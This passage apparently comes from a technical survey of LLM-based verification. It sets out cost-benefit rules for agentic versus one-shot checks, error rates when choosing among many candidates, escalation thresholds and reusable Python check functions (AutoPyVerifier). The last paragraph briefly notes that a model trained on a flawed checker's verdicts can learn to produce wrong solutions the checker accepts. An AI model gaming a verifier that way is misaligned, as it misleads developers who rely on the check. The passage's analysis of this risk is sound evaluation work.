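Repeated one-shot judging can also use a lot of compute. The default of eight repeats and three criteria takes 24 model calls for each comparison, and each call includes two run records. Developers can run these calls in parallel, but not the steps of an agentic check when each depends on the previous result. The one-shot method may therefore finish much sooner, even if it uses as many tokens.

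### A rule for when to pay

The choice between the two kinds of check comes down to expected losses. Let $w$ be the share of candidates that are wrong. The one-shot check has a false acceptance rate $a_1$ and a false rejection rate $r_1$, and the agentic check has rates $a_2$ and $r_2$. Accepting a wrong candidate costs $L_a$, rejecting a correct one costs $L_r$, and the agentic check costs $D$ more than the one-shot check. The agentic check pays when

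$$w(a_1-a_2)L_a+(1-w)(r_1-r_2)L_r>D$$

The first term is the expected saving from fewer false acceptances, and the second is that from fewer false rejections. Either term is negative if the agentic check makes more errors of that kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agentic check lowers the false acceptance rate from 20% to 5% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 6%. A false acceptance costs $50, a false rejection costs $5, and the agentic check costs an extra $1. The table shows the saving per candidate for two generators, one that is wrong 40% of the time and one that is wrong 5% of the time.

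| Invented figures, per candidate | Wrong 40% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving from fewer false acceptances | $3.00 | $0.38 |
| Saving from fewer false rejections | $0.12 | $0.19 |
| Total saving | $3.12 | $0.57 |
| Added cost | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The agentic check is worth its price for the first generator but not for the second, which makes fewer errors. The check breaks even when a generator is wrong about 11% of the time. The stakes also matter, because the check would be worth its price for the second generator too if each false acceptance cost more than about $108.

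By the same rule, GPT-5.1's citation lookups are hard to justify. When 2% of citations are faulty, the lookups prevent 0.26 false acceptances per 100 citations but add about 6.6 false rejections. Even if they were free, they would be worthwhile only if missing a faulty citation were more than about 25 times as bad as flagging a correct one. A journal especially concerned about invented references might accept that tradeoff, but a conference with few reviewers probably wouldn't.

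To apply the rule, a developer needs error rates measured on their own candidates. These rates can change with the generator, since a stronger model may make fewer mistakes that are harder to detect. In that case, the 5% column above would overstate the saving.

The one-shot rates should also come from the best one-shot check that the same money could buy. If the extra money would otherwise go to repeated judgements, then $D$ is zero, and $a_1$ and $r_1$ should be the rates after repetition. Published comparisons rarely provide these rates. In AgentV-RL's main comparison, the one-shot judge ran once per solution, and Kim and colleagues called theirs once per citation. The gains from repetition in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* suggest that giving one-shot judges an equal budget would narrow some of the reported leads, though probably not those that depend on evidence missing from the text.

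### False acceptance when choosing among many candidates

The rule above treats each candidate separately, which suits a developer deciding whether to accept a single patch. False acceptances matter more when a verifier chooses among many candidates, because each wrong candidate is another chance for an error to pass. If all 20 candidates for a hard problem are wrong, a verifier with independent errors and a 5% false acceptance rate passes at least one with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Reducing the rate to 1% lowers this to 18%.

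False rejections do much less harm if the pool contains several correct candidates. Suppose there are five correct candidates as well as the 20 wrong ones, and the verifier rejects 20% of correct candidates. If its errors are independent, it will reject all five only about three times in 10,000. On average, four correct candidates and one wrong one pass, so a random choice among those that pass is wrong a little less than one time in five. Halving the false acceptance rate would reduce that figure more than halving the false rejection rate.

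But errors are often correlated, and the effect depends on what they have in common. Suppose all 20 wrong candidates make the same mistake, and the verifier either catches it every time or misses it every time. With a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 5%, compared with 64% if the errors were independent. But when the verifier does miss the mistake, all 20 pass, and their agreement may look like strong confirmation.

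Correlation between repeated checks, as with AgentV-RL's two passes, is harmful because a second check that repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. A tool can reduce this correlation by providing evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading, as when the verifier runs both database queries. The tool won't reduce it if the model misunderstood the task and chose the wrong thing to run.

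### Escalating only the uncertain cases

One way to cut the cost is to start with a check that takes little compute and use the agentic check only for cases that remain uncertain. In the citation tests, the rule-based program reached a verdict on 86% of entries, so the combined system called Sonnet 4.6 on only about 14%. The combined system was also more accurate than a version in which Sonnet decided when to call the same program. It wrongly flagged 3.7% of correct citations, compared with 43.1% for the other version, because Sonnet could not overrule the program on entries the program had already settled.

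The saving might be smaller in practice. More than half of the test entries were faulty, while few real citations are, and the program left more entries undecided when the citations came from other fields. Sonnet also settled only about half of the entries it received, and the table counts the rest as faulty.

The decision rule can also set the threshold for escalation. Suppose the one-shot check has accepted a candidate and estimates a probability $p$ that it is wrong. Escalation catches most wrong candidates but rejects some correct ones, so it pays when

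$$p(1-a_2)L_a-(1-p)\,r_2L_r>D$$

Here $D$ is the full cost of the agentic check, because the developer runs it in addition to the first check. With the earlier invented figures and a cost of $1, the threshold is about 2.7%. The developer would run the agentic check on accepted candidates whose estimated chance of being wrong is above that threshold, and keep the rest. This assumes that the agentic check's error rates are the same for wrong candidates that passed the first check, which may be optimistic.

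The method also depends on how closely the first model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kim and colleagues found an average gap between the two of about 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini wrongly flagged fewer correct citations. Gemini's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which entries need the agentic check, which can't catch confident mistakes because those entries are never sent to it.

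A system can also use the type of task to decide when to run extra checks. Findeis and colleagues' judge used tools on nearly all the pairs of replies it was designed for, which covered factual, programming and mathematics tasks. It fell back on the original judge for 73.9% of other pairs, and accuracy on those other pairs fell by less than 2 points. Nine of the 30 failures the team inspected involved an unsuitable tool. For example, the judge checked the facts in two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the reply that refused.

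### Writing the check once

If many candidates need the same check, a model can write a program for it once and reuse it. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, and each function tests a property of an output. The system then runs 20 rounds of improvement. In each round, it picks a promising set, and one model call examines some of the outputs that the set wrongly accepted or rejected and suggests changes. A second call writes up to three revised sets, which the system tests on the labelled outputs.

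To choose which set to revise next, the system uses the score

$$\text{F1}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}}-\beta m+\gamma f$$

The square-root term raises the score of sets that the system has rarely revised. Here $t$ is the number of times it has chosen this set, and $T$ is the total number of choices so far. The third term lowers the score of large sets, where $m$ is the number of functions in the set. The last term adds a bonus, with $f=1$, if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones. Without the bonus, a set that passes every output could look better than it is. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights.

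The final sets contained one to six functions. The table shows F1 for functions written by two of the models. The original outputs came from GPT-4.1, and the last column shows F1 when the same functions are applied to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark and model writing the checks | First version | After the search | On another model's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
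| Function calls, GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Function calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Instruction following, GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| Instruction following, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The search made large improvements in most cases, but some of the resulting checks worked poorly on another model's outputs. GPT-5.4's function-call checks scored 49.7 on those outputs, the same as the first version of the checks. The scores after the search probably overestimate performance on new data, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the functions by their F1 on the same labelled outputs and reported the best run. The transfer test used another model's outputs on the same benchmark problems, so it doesn't show how well the functions would work on new problems.

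Running a few Python functions usually costs much less than a model call, so most of the expense is in labelling the outputs and searching for good functions. If this setup costs $S$ and the functions then check $n$ candidates, it adds $S/n$ to the cost of each check. A hypothetical $200 setup adds $2 per candidate for 100 candidates and 2 cents for 10,000. Raghavendra and colleagues spread the setup over 16 patches by having an agent explore a repository once and write criteria for judging them all.

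If a reused program contains a mistake, it will also keep rejecting the same kind of correct solution or accepting the same kind of wrong one, whereas a verifier that writes a new check for each candidate may make different mistakes. If a developer trains a model on the program's verdicts, the model can learn to produce the wrong solutions that the program accepts. It therefore makes sense to use some of the resources saved by reuse for agentic or human checks of a random sample, including candidates that the program accepted, and to revise the program when the generator or the type of task changes.
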